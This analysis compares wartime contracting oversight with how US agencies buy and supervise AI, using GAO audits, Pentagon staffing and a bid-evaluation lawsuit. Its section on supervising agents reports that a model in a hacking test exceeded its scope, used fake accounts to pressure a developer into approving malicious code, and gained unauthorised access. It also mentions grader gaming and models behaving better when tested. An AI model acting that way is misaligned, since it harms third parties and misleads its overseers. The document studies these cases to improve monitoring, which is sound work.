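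Only Warren and Huff tested the war zones directly, estimating effects separately for Iraq and Afghanistan in a sample of 4.6 million Pentagon contracts from 2005 to 2010. On newly written contracts in the two countries, having 10 percent more contracting officers was associated with final costs nearly 5 percent lower, about the same as elsewhere, and with somewhat more open competition. On orders under existing umbrella contracts such as LOGCAP, having more officers was not associated with lower costs, and the estimate pointed slightly towards higher ones. About 600 of these large orders made up some 70 percent of the sample's unclassified spending in the two countries, so more contracting officers might have saved little where the Army spent most.

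This is thin evidence about wartime contracting, however. Pentagon offices are so large that retirements barely change their staffing, so the researchers had no chance variation in staffing like Warren's. They also counted only civilian contracting officers, although many of those in Iraq were in uniform. More than nine in ten of the war-zone contracts came from a single Army office, and the Army data stop in 2008. The estimate therefore depends largely on how one office's civilian staff changed over four years.

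Contract records are less informative in a war. Officials terminated fewer than 0.1 percent of the contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan, and never modified about nine in ten of the small fixed-price ones. In a well-run peacetime office this might mean that the work went smoothly, but in Iraq it could equally mean that nobody had checked, as with the Kuwait files that had no proper record that goods had arrived.

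The studies also didn't count CORs, who were at the centre of most of the wartime cases. Warren counted contracting officers, who often leave contract management to others, especially in larger agencies. The Army therefore can't judge from these results whether a second COR at a dining hall would have been worth the cost. The finding that competence matters more for complex purchases suggests that skilled CORs would matter at least as much in a war zone. To test this, the Pentagon would have to collect data such as the hours each COR spent on a contract, the COR's trade, and the faults found after the government accepted the work.

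## How US agencies buy and monitor AI, 2025–2026

The government lacks such records for AI purchases as well as for wartime contracting. Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), but the agencies GAO examined did not systematically record what they learned from buying it. A second GAO study, published that October, covers AI in the Pentagon. Neither study measures how often AI purchases go wrong, but both describe how officials choose, specify and check what they buy. Much of the contracting trouble in Iraq and Afghanistan began at those steps.

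For the April study, the auditors picked 13 purchases: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). They read the 44 contracts and agreements behind these purchases, dated September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials who ran them. One system compares travellers' faces at airport security. Another, the Pentagon's Maven, searches images for potential targets that people then assess. The auditors chose the 13 for variety, so the sample can't show how common any problem is across the government.

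### Who starts a purchase, and what the agency buys

Some agencies looked for AI to meet a need they had already identified. VA looked at existing products, then hired a company to develop software that would search veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. In other cases the vendor introduced the AI. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

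Planning a purchase takes longer than accepting what a vendor offers, but it gives the agency time to write terms about AI into the contract. GAO warned that without such terms an agency may face unexpected costs and "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time. GSA never defined what its maintenance chatbot had to do, so it presumably had little basis for holding the vendor responsible if the answers were poor.

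Oversight also depends on the legal form of the deal. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed "other transaction" agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements are mostly exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). They attract companies that don't want to adopt government accounting or give up intellectual property, but GAO had earlier found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Pentagon's 2026 rule requiring a contracting officer's representative (COR) for service contracts is part of the FAR system, so it presumably does not cover these agreements.

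Most of the 44 contracts and agreements were for services. Officials often bought access to an AI system that the vendor kept running and updating, rather than finished software. Those in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told the auditors that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm. GAO concluded that buying AI as a service is often the better choice, because a system that keeps changing needs continuing assessment. Buying AI is therefore more like contracting for a service, such as running a dining hall, than buying equipment, such as a tank. Even if an agency tests a system thoroughly on delivery, it still has to check whether the system works six months later.

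### Six difficulties

GAO sorted the problems that officials described into six areas: access to experts, testing and evaluation, requirements and contract terms, rights over data and intellectual property, slow purchasing procedures, and price. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed (the four buyers and the Department of Commerce) reported difficulty in every area. The responses were unanimous partly because the auditors started with problems that most of the agencies had raised, then checked whether the others had them too.

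The shortage of experts is the closest match to the wartime cases. VA officials buying software to help process benefits claims said they struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency relied on specialists to oversee a vendor whose software looks for unusual network activity, but they had trouble getting data scientists and security experts, and the work fell behind. Officials at both agencies knew what expertise they lacked, whereas in Iraq nobody at the LOGCAP office or the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) knew enough about wiring to recognise that they needed an electrician.

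Testing was difficult even for agencies with expertise. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, said that there are no well-defined universal tests for AI because the systems vary so much. GSA was repeatedly running the same tests on leading models, partly to judge whether a new version was worth its often much higher price. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities hit by disasters draft plans for reducing future damage. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA ordered through an existing one, which did not let it require the vendor to test the system after the award. The Army ran into a similar problem when, for convenience, it hired interrogators through a computer-services agreement, although GAO did not suggest that FEMA had broken any rules.

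Weak requirements have made AI contracts hard to enforce. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials then found they couldn't hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the project depended on, and they began adding performance measures to later contracts. VA officials, who said their standard security clauses were out of date for AI, had to write stronger ones.

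Problems with data rights appeared later, when they were harder to fix. A second FEMA system assessed building damage from aerial images. FEMA could not share the results with other federal agencies and the states because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract. Maven's lawyers, managers and contracting staff held a two-day meeting on data rights to avoid this kind of mistake, but still wanted more training.

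Buyers also complained that the normal process was too slow. VA's senior leaders said that a contract under the FAR could take two years to award, by which time they were no longer buying innovation. In Iraq, by contrast, the war left contracting officers too little time. Either problem can lead to a badly written contract, in the first case because an official who can't wait two years will use whatever agreement already exists.

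The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on its XM-30 infantry vehicle, but proposals included licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year. The fees would have added more than $500 million a year for the fleet to the cost of the vehicles themselves, so the Army sensibly refused and looked for a cheaper arrangement. Other costs are harder to foresee. Officials at Project Linchpin, which is building the Army's shared AI infrastructure, said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing power needed to keep it running.

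### What M-25-22 asks of buyers

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued its main instructions for buying AI, memorandum M-25-22, in April 2025. GAO found that the memo's contents corresponded to all six areas of difficulty.

Before buying AI, an agency should bring together people who know contracting, technology, security, privacy, law and budgets. It should research the market and invite vendors to offer clear licences, open pricing, and data and models the agency can move to another supplier. The budget office also encourages agencies to describe the results they want instead of dictating how the vendor should work.

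The contract should settle who owns the data, how the vendor may use government data, how the vendor will protect privacy, and how the agency can avoid depending on one company. The budget office encourages agencies to test a system before signing. After the award, an appropriate official must authorise the system before deployment, and the agency must oversee it throughout the contract. If the agency decides not to extend the contract, it must work with the vendor to carry out the terms on rights and data.

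A further rule covers "high-impact" AI, the government's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. Agencies should work out early whether a purchase is likely to be high-impact and tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide.

One of the most useful instructions is that agencies test independently, using data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles what the system will meet in use. The State Department's contracting officer's representative in Iraq broke this principle when he checked DynCorp's invoices against a roster DynCorp had written. Similarly, a good test score is very weak evidence of how an AI system will perform if the vendor has seen the questions.

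But the memorandum works only through the agencies' own policies, which the budget office told them to update by 29 December 2025. GAO had already found that VA did not fully carry out earlier budget-office guidance on coordinated purchasing and missed chances to save billions of dollars. The instruction to assemble a team of experts is also of limited use to an agency that can't hire them, and according to GAO, VA has reported difficulty hiring and developing an AI workforce.

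### Lessons that nobody wrote down

Under M-25-22, agencies should share what they learn, including contract clauses that worked, through an online collection that GSA maintains. Officials at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, VA and GSA told GAO for its April study that they were not prepared to do this because their policies did not require anyone to record lessons. GAO read the policies and confirmed that they had no such requirement.

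VA retired its suicide-prevention software in January 2023 after deciding that it was not enough of an improvement to justify the extra cost. Nobody documented the experience, although VA had several other AI purchases for the same purpose. FEMA officials noticed that their damage-assessment system had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to do worse on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but left no record for other FEMA staff who might use the same contract. FEMA extended the vendor's work for another twelve months and had retired the system by February 2026. The units in Iraq that kept no shared record of electrocutions had the same problem, with deadlier results.

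Some teams learned from experience. Maven's managers began giving small contracts to several vendors and testing their systems before committing to a larger purchase. GSA chose to pay for its government-wide chatbot service by use because it expected most employees would not use it much. But officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its staff to collect lessons and submit them to GSA. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

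### The Pentagon's Responsible AI office

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's October study, *Artificial Intelligence*. The true number is probably higher. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials were still gathering information when they gave the figure, and GAO has noted that the department is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies must submit. For the April study, the auditors had worked from a classified Pentagon list of over 200 AI-related activities. The two totals may not count the same things, so they don't show how fast AI use grew.

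Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making these systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The Pentagon also expects the approach to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops will more readily use systems they trust. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, so its head now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Gansler would have recognised the risk, since he thought contracting suffered from having no one senior enough to argue with the generals.

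A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an ethicist. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), only three were filled in February 2026, and officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the others during its restructuring. The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI had 64 tasks, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four parts of the department said they ran into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force had difficulty getting other services' practices while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed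 meeting, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. When GAO published its report, both were still open and GAO had set no date for completing them.

The department was meanwhile giving more priority to speed. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force, set new timelines for development, and directed the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with it. As part of Responsible AI, the strategy requires the department to use models free from vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it.

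The rule on usage policies has a reasonable basis, since a contractor has no authority over how the military operates and the law still applies. But a vendor's policy is one more check on how people use a system. Without it, the department depends more on its own reviewers, and the CDAO had vacancies while the operational test office lost well over half of its authorised civilian posts in 2025.

### Ten answers about requirements and monitoring

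For the October study, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies for intelligence, mapping and threat reduction. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

Nine of the ten had set up or begun setting up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. When asked about their specific systems, however, four respondents said none of the requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, EconoTimes reports. Four had not identified their system's operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know.

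Bot Mutiny reports two practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said it had too little insight into the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

Ten answers can't represent 378 uses, and each component was describing its own work. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, when the council had not met for months, so the answers may describe a low point. But an office that volunteers that it has not identified a system's risks is probably telling the truth.

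### Agents at the Defense Logistics Agency

The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously by September, according to its chief information officer (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*).

That number is a poor measure of the risk, because an agent that copies figures from one form to another needs much less supervision than one that orders spare parts. It would be more useful to know what each agent may do without a person's approval and who is responsible for noticing when it goes wrong. GAO's two studies don't include this information, because the logistics agency was in neither sample.

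The rules about CORs may not settle it either. If a company runs the agents under an ordinary service contract, the contracting officer will usually have to appoint a COR. If the agency's own staff built them, there may be no contractor to supervise, and monitoring the agents falls to whichever office uses them. That office may have lost the people best able to do it, since someone who used to do a task by hand is often the quickest to see that a result is wrong. The logistics agency was automating some of its personnel work while the Pentagon was cutting its civilian staff.

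### AI in the contracting office

Contracting staff have begun using AI in their own work, including to help evaluate bids. A dispute over a contract at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico shows how hard it can be to find out what the AI did.

The Army wanted a company to provide engineering support for weapons tests there. Trax International bid about $420 million and Southwest Range Services, which already had the work, bid about $449 million. The Army chose Southwest Range, judging that its stronger proposal was worth the extra $29 million. Trax protested to GAO, which rules on such disputes as well as doing audits. Trax complained, among other things, that the Army had marked its proposal down for planning to "mirror" the range's organisation when taking over the existing staff, and said it had proposed no such thing.

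The Army conceded that this weakness was a mistake, but GAO denied the protest on 14 May in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026). The official who made the award had based his comparison on Southwest Range's strengths and had not mentioned the weakness when explaining why that company's proposal was better, so GAO concluded that the error had not caused Trax to lose the contract.

In late July Trax sued in the US Court of Federal Claims, asking for a new evaluation. It called the mistake a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army declined to comment on the case. It had said earlier that the official who made the award did not use AI, but Trax complains that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did, according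 to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*.

The mistake alone is weak evidence of AI use. Trax had told GAO that its proposal did mention mirroring once, in a different section, so a careless human reader could have made the same error. Trax's better argument is that the official simply adopted the board's findings, and that nothing in the record shows whether a person or a tool identified the strengths credited to Southwest Range. If Trax is right, an AI error could have affected the decision even though the official never used the software. State's review of DynCorp's invoices had a similar weakness, because each reviewer relied on the other.

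Salient CRGT made a similar claim before Trax, alleging that a Pentagon agency had used AI instead of employees to evaluate bids. GAO treated the allegation as abandoned in January 2026, and Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* suggests that the company lacked the information to support it. A losing bidder usually sees only what the agency discloses.

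The Pentagon has stated in several recent calls for bids that it uses AI to help evaluate proposals. Some government wording reserves all final judgements for officials, but an official could still sign without having read the proposals. National Law Review lists subtler risks than invented facts, including that a model may leave out details, blur the differences between competing bids, or produce standard phrases that hide whether anyone formed a judgement.

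Federal News Network reports that no federal acquisition rule specifically governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Ira Rushing, a lawyer it interviewed, thinks an agency must still be able to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's work. David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, wrote in an op-ed for Washington Technology that few civilian agencies report bid evaluation as a high-impact use of AI. He told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that agencies have therefore either not adopted the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses or not disclosed them.

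### The comparison with 2007

The Gansler Commission began work after bribery cases and a visible breakdown in Kuwait. GAO chose the AI purchases it audited for variety and reported no comparable disaster among them. There is therefore less evidence of harm from AI purchases, which could mean that agencies are supervising AI better or that few people have looked closely.

The commission could measure the staff shortage, most clearly at DCMA, which had lost more than half of its civilians. The only firm equivalent for AI is the seven vacancies among ten Responsible AI posts. That division supports policy and assessment across the department, and the services are responsible for their own systems, so dividing the 378 uses among its three staff would be misleading. The Pentagon has not finished identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026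 and said that it needed more money to carry out GAO's recommendation in full. GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. For the department as a whole, there are complaints of a shortage but no count. The Army was in a somewhat similar position in 2007, when it could not give the commission consistent data on its contracting staff.

Training is the least documented area. In 2007, just over half of the Army's contracting staff were certified for their posts. Certification is a poor measure of skill, but neither GAO study gives even a similar figure for people who buy or supervise AI. GSA holds monthly meetings where officials learn about buying and using AI, and Congress had reserved part of the Pentagon's 2022 training money for the subject. Maven's managers still asked for more help with contract clauses, and the VA team lacked the expertise to compare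 vendors. These accounts suggest a shortage of skill but don't show how large it is.

The evidence of a gap is strongest for requirements. Like the units that ordered services in a war zone, Maven's buyers were too rushed to define what they needed. Four of the ten survey respondents said that nothing in their system's requirements matched the department's principles. Those answers may overstate the problem, because a system can meet sensible safety requirements that don't use the department's terms. But Maven's officials described what happened when they tried to enforce a contract without such requirements.

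Seven of the ten AI systems were due to have continuous monitoring, while in Kuwait only about a quarter of service contracts had a trained and appointed COR in July 2007. The AI figure counts plans and the Kuwait figure counted people in post, so the AI systems may not be better monitored. The three respondents who did not know about monitoring may have had colleagues who did, or their systems may not yet have been in use. The weakness is clearer for FEMA's planning software, because its contract did not allow the agency to require testing after the award. To show whether the other systems are monitored, the Pentagon would need to record, for each of its 378 or more AI uses, who checks the output, how often, and what they have found.

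## What a buyer needs in order to supervise AI agents

Suppose a supply agency runs 200 AI agents that order spare parts, answer suppliers' emails and update stock records. The Defense Logistics Agency has reported nearly that many agents. Whoever supervises them has to do what the brigade, the contracting officer and the COR did for a dining hall: state the requirement, test the service before accepting it, sample the work, read the records, stop the service when it goes wrong, and seek redress from the seller. These tasks take different skills, and an agency that has one or two of those skills could easily assume it has the rest.

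### Stating the requirement

Supervising an AI agent takes someone who knows the job it does. A clerk who has ordered parts for ten years would suspect that an order for 400 hydraulic pumps should have been for 40, and could write a rule that unusually large orders need approval. A programmer or a lawyer probably wouldn't think to write that rule.

A requirement for agents also has to state which methods are forbidden, because an agent may use methods that a person in the same job would never consider. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real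 people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's generally released models, so a supply agency should expect milder trouble. But its agents will also have internet access, and a requirement that amounts to "get the part by Friday" lets them choose the methods.

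The instructions must also describe the agent's surroundings correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Similarly, an agent may freely delete entries from live inventory records if its instructions wrongly describe them as a practice copy.

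Buyers also have to be careful about how they measure success. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows new models closely, says he thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression based partly on other users' reactions. Similarly, if the agency rates its agents on how fast they close requests, the agents may close some without finding the requested part.

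### Testing before acceptance

Testing takes someone who can design tests and who knows how a good result can mislead. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. The model has two protections against biological misuse: its own refusals and separate classifiers. With both on, it refused every request in a test about evading biosecurity screening. But an early variant tested with the classifiers off rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent an updated variant that refused every request (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The testers had received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and had new versions by 6 November.

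The weak layer was like the ungrounded pump above Ryan Maseth's shower, which worked normally until something else failed. An acceptance test with every layer switched on would have missed it. But few buyers could run SecureBio's test, because the seller has to hand over a version of the model with some of its protection removed. The fix may also be narrower than it looks, since a model that refuses every request in the test that exposed the fault might still comply with others.

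### Three reviewers and 10,000 actions

Each of the agency's 200 agents takes 50 actions a day, such as sending a message or placing an order, so together they take 10,000. Three reviewers each check 80 actions a day, spending six minutes on each if they work eight hours without breaks. Together they check 240 actions, or 2.4 percent of the total.

Suppose that 0.1 percent of the actions are harmful, such as a duplicate payment or a cancelled order for something a hospital needs. That makes 10 a day. If the reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions they see, then on average:

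10,000 actions × 0.1% harmful × 2.4% reviewed × 50% recognised = 0.12 caught per day

The reviewers catch one about every eight days, after some 80 have occurred.

Hiring three more reviewers would double the share of actions reviewed to 4.8 percent. Training the existing three to recognise every harmful action they review would double the recognition rate to 100 percent. Either change would result in about one catch every four days, because the two rates are multiplied. Training could not raise recognition any further. Reviewing every action would take 125 reviewers, and at 50 percent recognition they would still miss half of the harmful ones.

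| Arrangement | Caught per day | Harmful actions for each one caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, random sample, recognise half | 0.12 | 83 |
| Six reviewers, random sample, recognise half | 0.24 | 42 |
| Three reviewers, random sample, recognise all | 0.24 | 42 |
| Three reviewers, sample from the 500 riskiest actions, recognise half | 1.92 | 5 |
| 125 reviewers, every action, recognise half | 5 | 2 |

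The fourth row assumes that simple rules can pick out 500 actions a day, such as large payments and deletions, and that these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If so, reviewers would find sixteen times as many harmful actions as they would by checking the same number at random. The rules cost almost nothing to run. Writing them takes the same knowledge of the job as writing the requirement, and the agency needs to know enough statistics to sample the other 9,500 actions occasionally in case the rules are wrong. The agency could also hold the 500 actions until someone approves them, which would take seven reviewers and stop about four harmful actions a day.

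Reviewers may also flag harmless actions by mistake. If they wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless actions, they raise 2.4 false alarms a day, or 20 for every real catch, and whoever receives the alarms may soon stop reading them carefully. Two weeks without a catch is also weak evidence that few harmful actions occurred. Under the original arrangement, reviewers would go 14 days without a catch nearly one time in five, while about 140 harmful actions occurred.

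Finding one harmful action helps much more when all the harmful actions have the same cause. If one badly configured agent is behind all ten, switching it off stops them, but if ten agents each made an unrelated mistake, the reviewer has found only one and the other nine remain undetected in the records.

### Reading logs, stopping agents and seeking redress

Reading logs takes an investigator's skills, such as following one order through several systems and noticing a missing step. The best records come from systems outside the agent, such as the mail server and the payment system. An agent's own summary is a poor check on its work, just as DynCorp's roster was a poor check on DynCorp's invoices.

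Stopping an agent depends more on authority than on knowledge. An agency can usually cut off an agent's access in seconds if it has decided in advance who may do so, including at night. That person also needs to know what happens to half-finished orders and who will place them by hand in the meantime. An agency that has let go the clerks who could do this work will be reluctant to stop an agent it doubts.

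To get redress, the agency needs a contracts lawyer who can show a term that the seller broke, a log of the event and, ideally, proof that the agency complained promptly. If the agency's own staff wrote the instructions or clicked "approve", the seller could argue, as DynCorp did over the Baghdad camp, that the customer had agreed to the work. If a software firm builds the agents on another company's model, the agency's claim is against the software firm, and the agency may have no contract with the model's maker.

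### How well experts judge AI work

The 50 percent recognition rate was an assumption. A trained clerk might do better with routine orders, but experts have trouble with more advanced work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, and each researcher read 15 proposals in 90 minutes, or six minutes per proposal, the same time the supply agency's reviewers have. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

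The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement across all the revised judgements was 49 percent, so discussion by itself did not help. But in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, others agreed 68 percent of the time. For a final test set of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements with a wide gap in scores, and estimated experts' accuracy on that set at 77 percent.

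A buyer could use this by asking reviewers to record how sure they are and sending doubtful cases to someone else, though most cases in this study were doubtful. The result is limited because six minutes is not long and some of the researchers had only six months' experience. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so agreement doesn't show that the reviewers were right. The study also tested choosing between research plans, which is harder than noticing a duplicate payment.

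AI work can also look better than it is. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with human papers published in 2026. Experts who reviewed both without knowing which was which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Presentation is the quickest thing to judge in six minutes, so a reviewer of agents should distrust a well-written explanation and check the order itself.

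On some tasks the agent may be better than the reviewer. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with 24 experts at choosing experiments for eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. An expert who had to approve its choices would presumably have rejected some good ones. In such cases it is better for a buyer to judge the results, as long as they arrive soon and someone can measure them.

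A buyer cannot wait for results when the question is whether something terrible could happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims that nobody intended). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

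The reviewers worked from an internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert customer who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

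Evaluators with better access were still uncertain about some questions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to combine it. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

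A supply agency doesn't have to answer such questions itself, but it depends on the answers whenever it connects one of these models to its payment system. Outside review can at least get a seller to correct its argument. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and METR then updated its review because it expected changes to the public version.

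### What makes agents easier to supervise than contractors

An agent, unlike a cook or interrogator, can leave a record of everything it does, so a buyer can review its past work in a way no government could have reviewed five years of meals in Iraq. After finding the unauthorised access described above, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first automated pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed.

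Complete logs help only if someone reads the relevant ones. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. It missed a set that had also had internet access and that contained an incident from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering files for METR. Anthropic was searching its own logs on its own computers, whereas the supply agency would have only the records it keeps itself and those its contract entitles it to see.

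Buyers can also have an agent process the same order 3,000 times overnight under identical conditions, a test they couldn't run on a kitchen. Rare faults take many trials to find. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions would have a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. The agency would need about 3,000 clean tests to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate was below 0.1 percent, and even at that rate, 10,000 daily actions would include about 10 harmful ones.

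This arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble real use. Some models notice that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave better as a result. METR (2026) dealt with this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and based its confidence partly on the weeks the model had already been in public use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. For a supply agency, ordinary differences between tests and real use probably matter more. Real suppliers send garbled invoices, prices change, and the seller may replace the model, after which the agency has to start its 3,000 tests again.

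AI reviewers could make the biggest difference to these numbers. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 10,000 actions and passes the 240 most suspicious to the three people. If those 240 include 6 of the 10 harmful actions, the people would catch three a day instead of one every eight days.

AI reviewers seem to work best on narrow questions, such as whether an agent contacted an outside address. In Anthropic's larger search, Claude found all four incidents that were already known. This is a small test, because a reviewer that catches only 80 percent of incidents would find all four about 41 percent of the time. Claude was also checking other Claude models, so the search could not reveal mistakes that all Claude models miss.

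On questions of judgement the results are much worse. The best AI model in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60 percent of the time at its highest effort setting and 48 percent at its lowest. Most of the others did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them.

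Shared blind spots like these limit what a second AI reviewer adds. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent get past both. If they run on the same model, they may miss the same 30 percent, in which case the second adds nothing. The agency can use models from different companies, although that may not remove a weakness common to all of them. It can also plant known harmful actions among the actions under review and count how many each reviewer finds. Testing the three people the same way would let the agency check the assumed 50 percent.

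A small buyer could also rely on specialists it shares with other buyers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models for their governments. One such team can support thousands of organisations that could not hire their own, as the borrowed construction engineers supported bases across Iraq.

Shared evaluators depend on the seller for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. In the November assessment that followed, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move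 faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

Evaluators also make mistakes. The UK institute's hacking exercise affected real people partly because its cybersecurity tests included internet access as standard, a practice it has since ended. Newer models behaved better in the institute's tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed they were being tested. And a government evaluator tests the model, not the supply agency's 200 agents with their particular passwords and instructions, so it would have no reason to know that 400 pumps is too many.

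### The European rule on competent supervisors

The European Union has made part of this a legal duty. Article 26 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding asylum claims. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The supplier must design the system so that these supervisors can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

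The Act's references to "competence" and "authority" address two of the weaknesses in the wartime cases, where CORs often couldn't recognise bad work and had no power to stop it. But the Act doesn't specify how many supervisors a system needs or how much of its output they must see. The Pentagon's rule that a COR must have "sufficient time" leaves the same gap. An employer whose three trained reviewers looked at 2.4 percent of an AI system's decisions on job applicants could plausibly argue that it complied.

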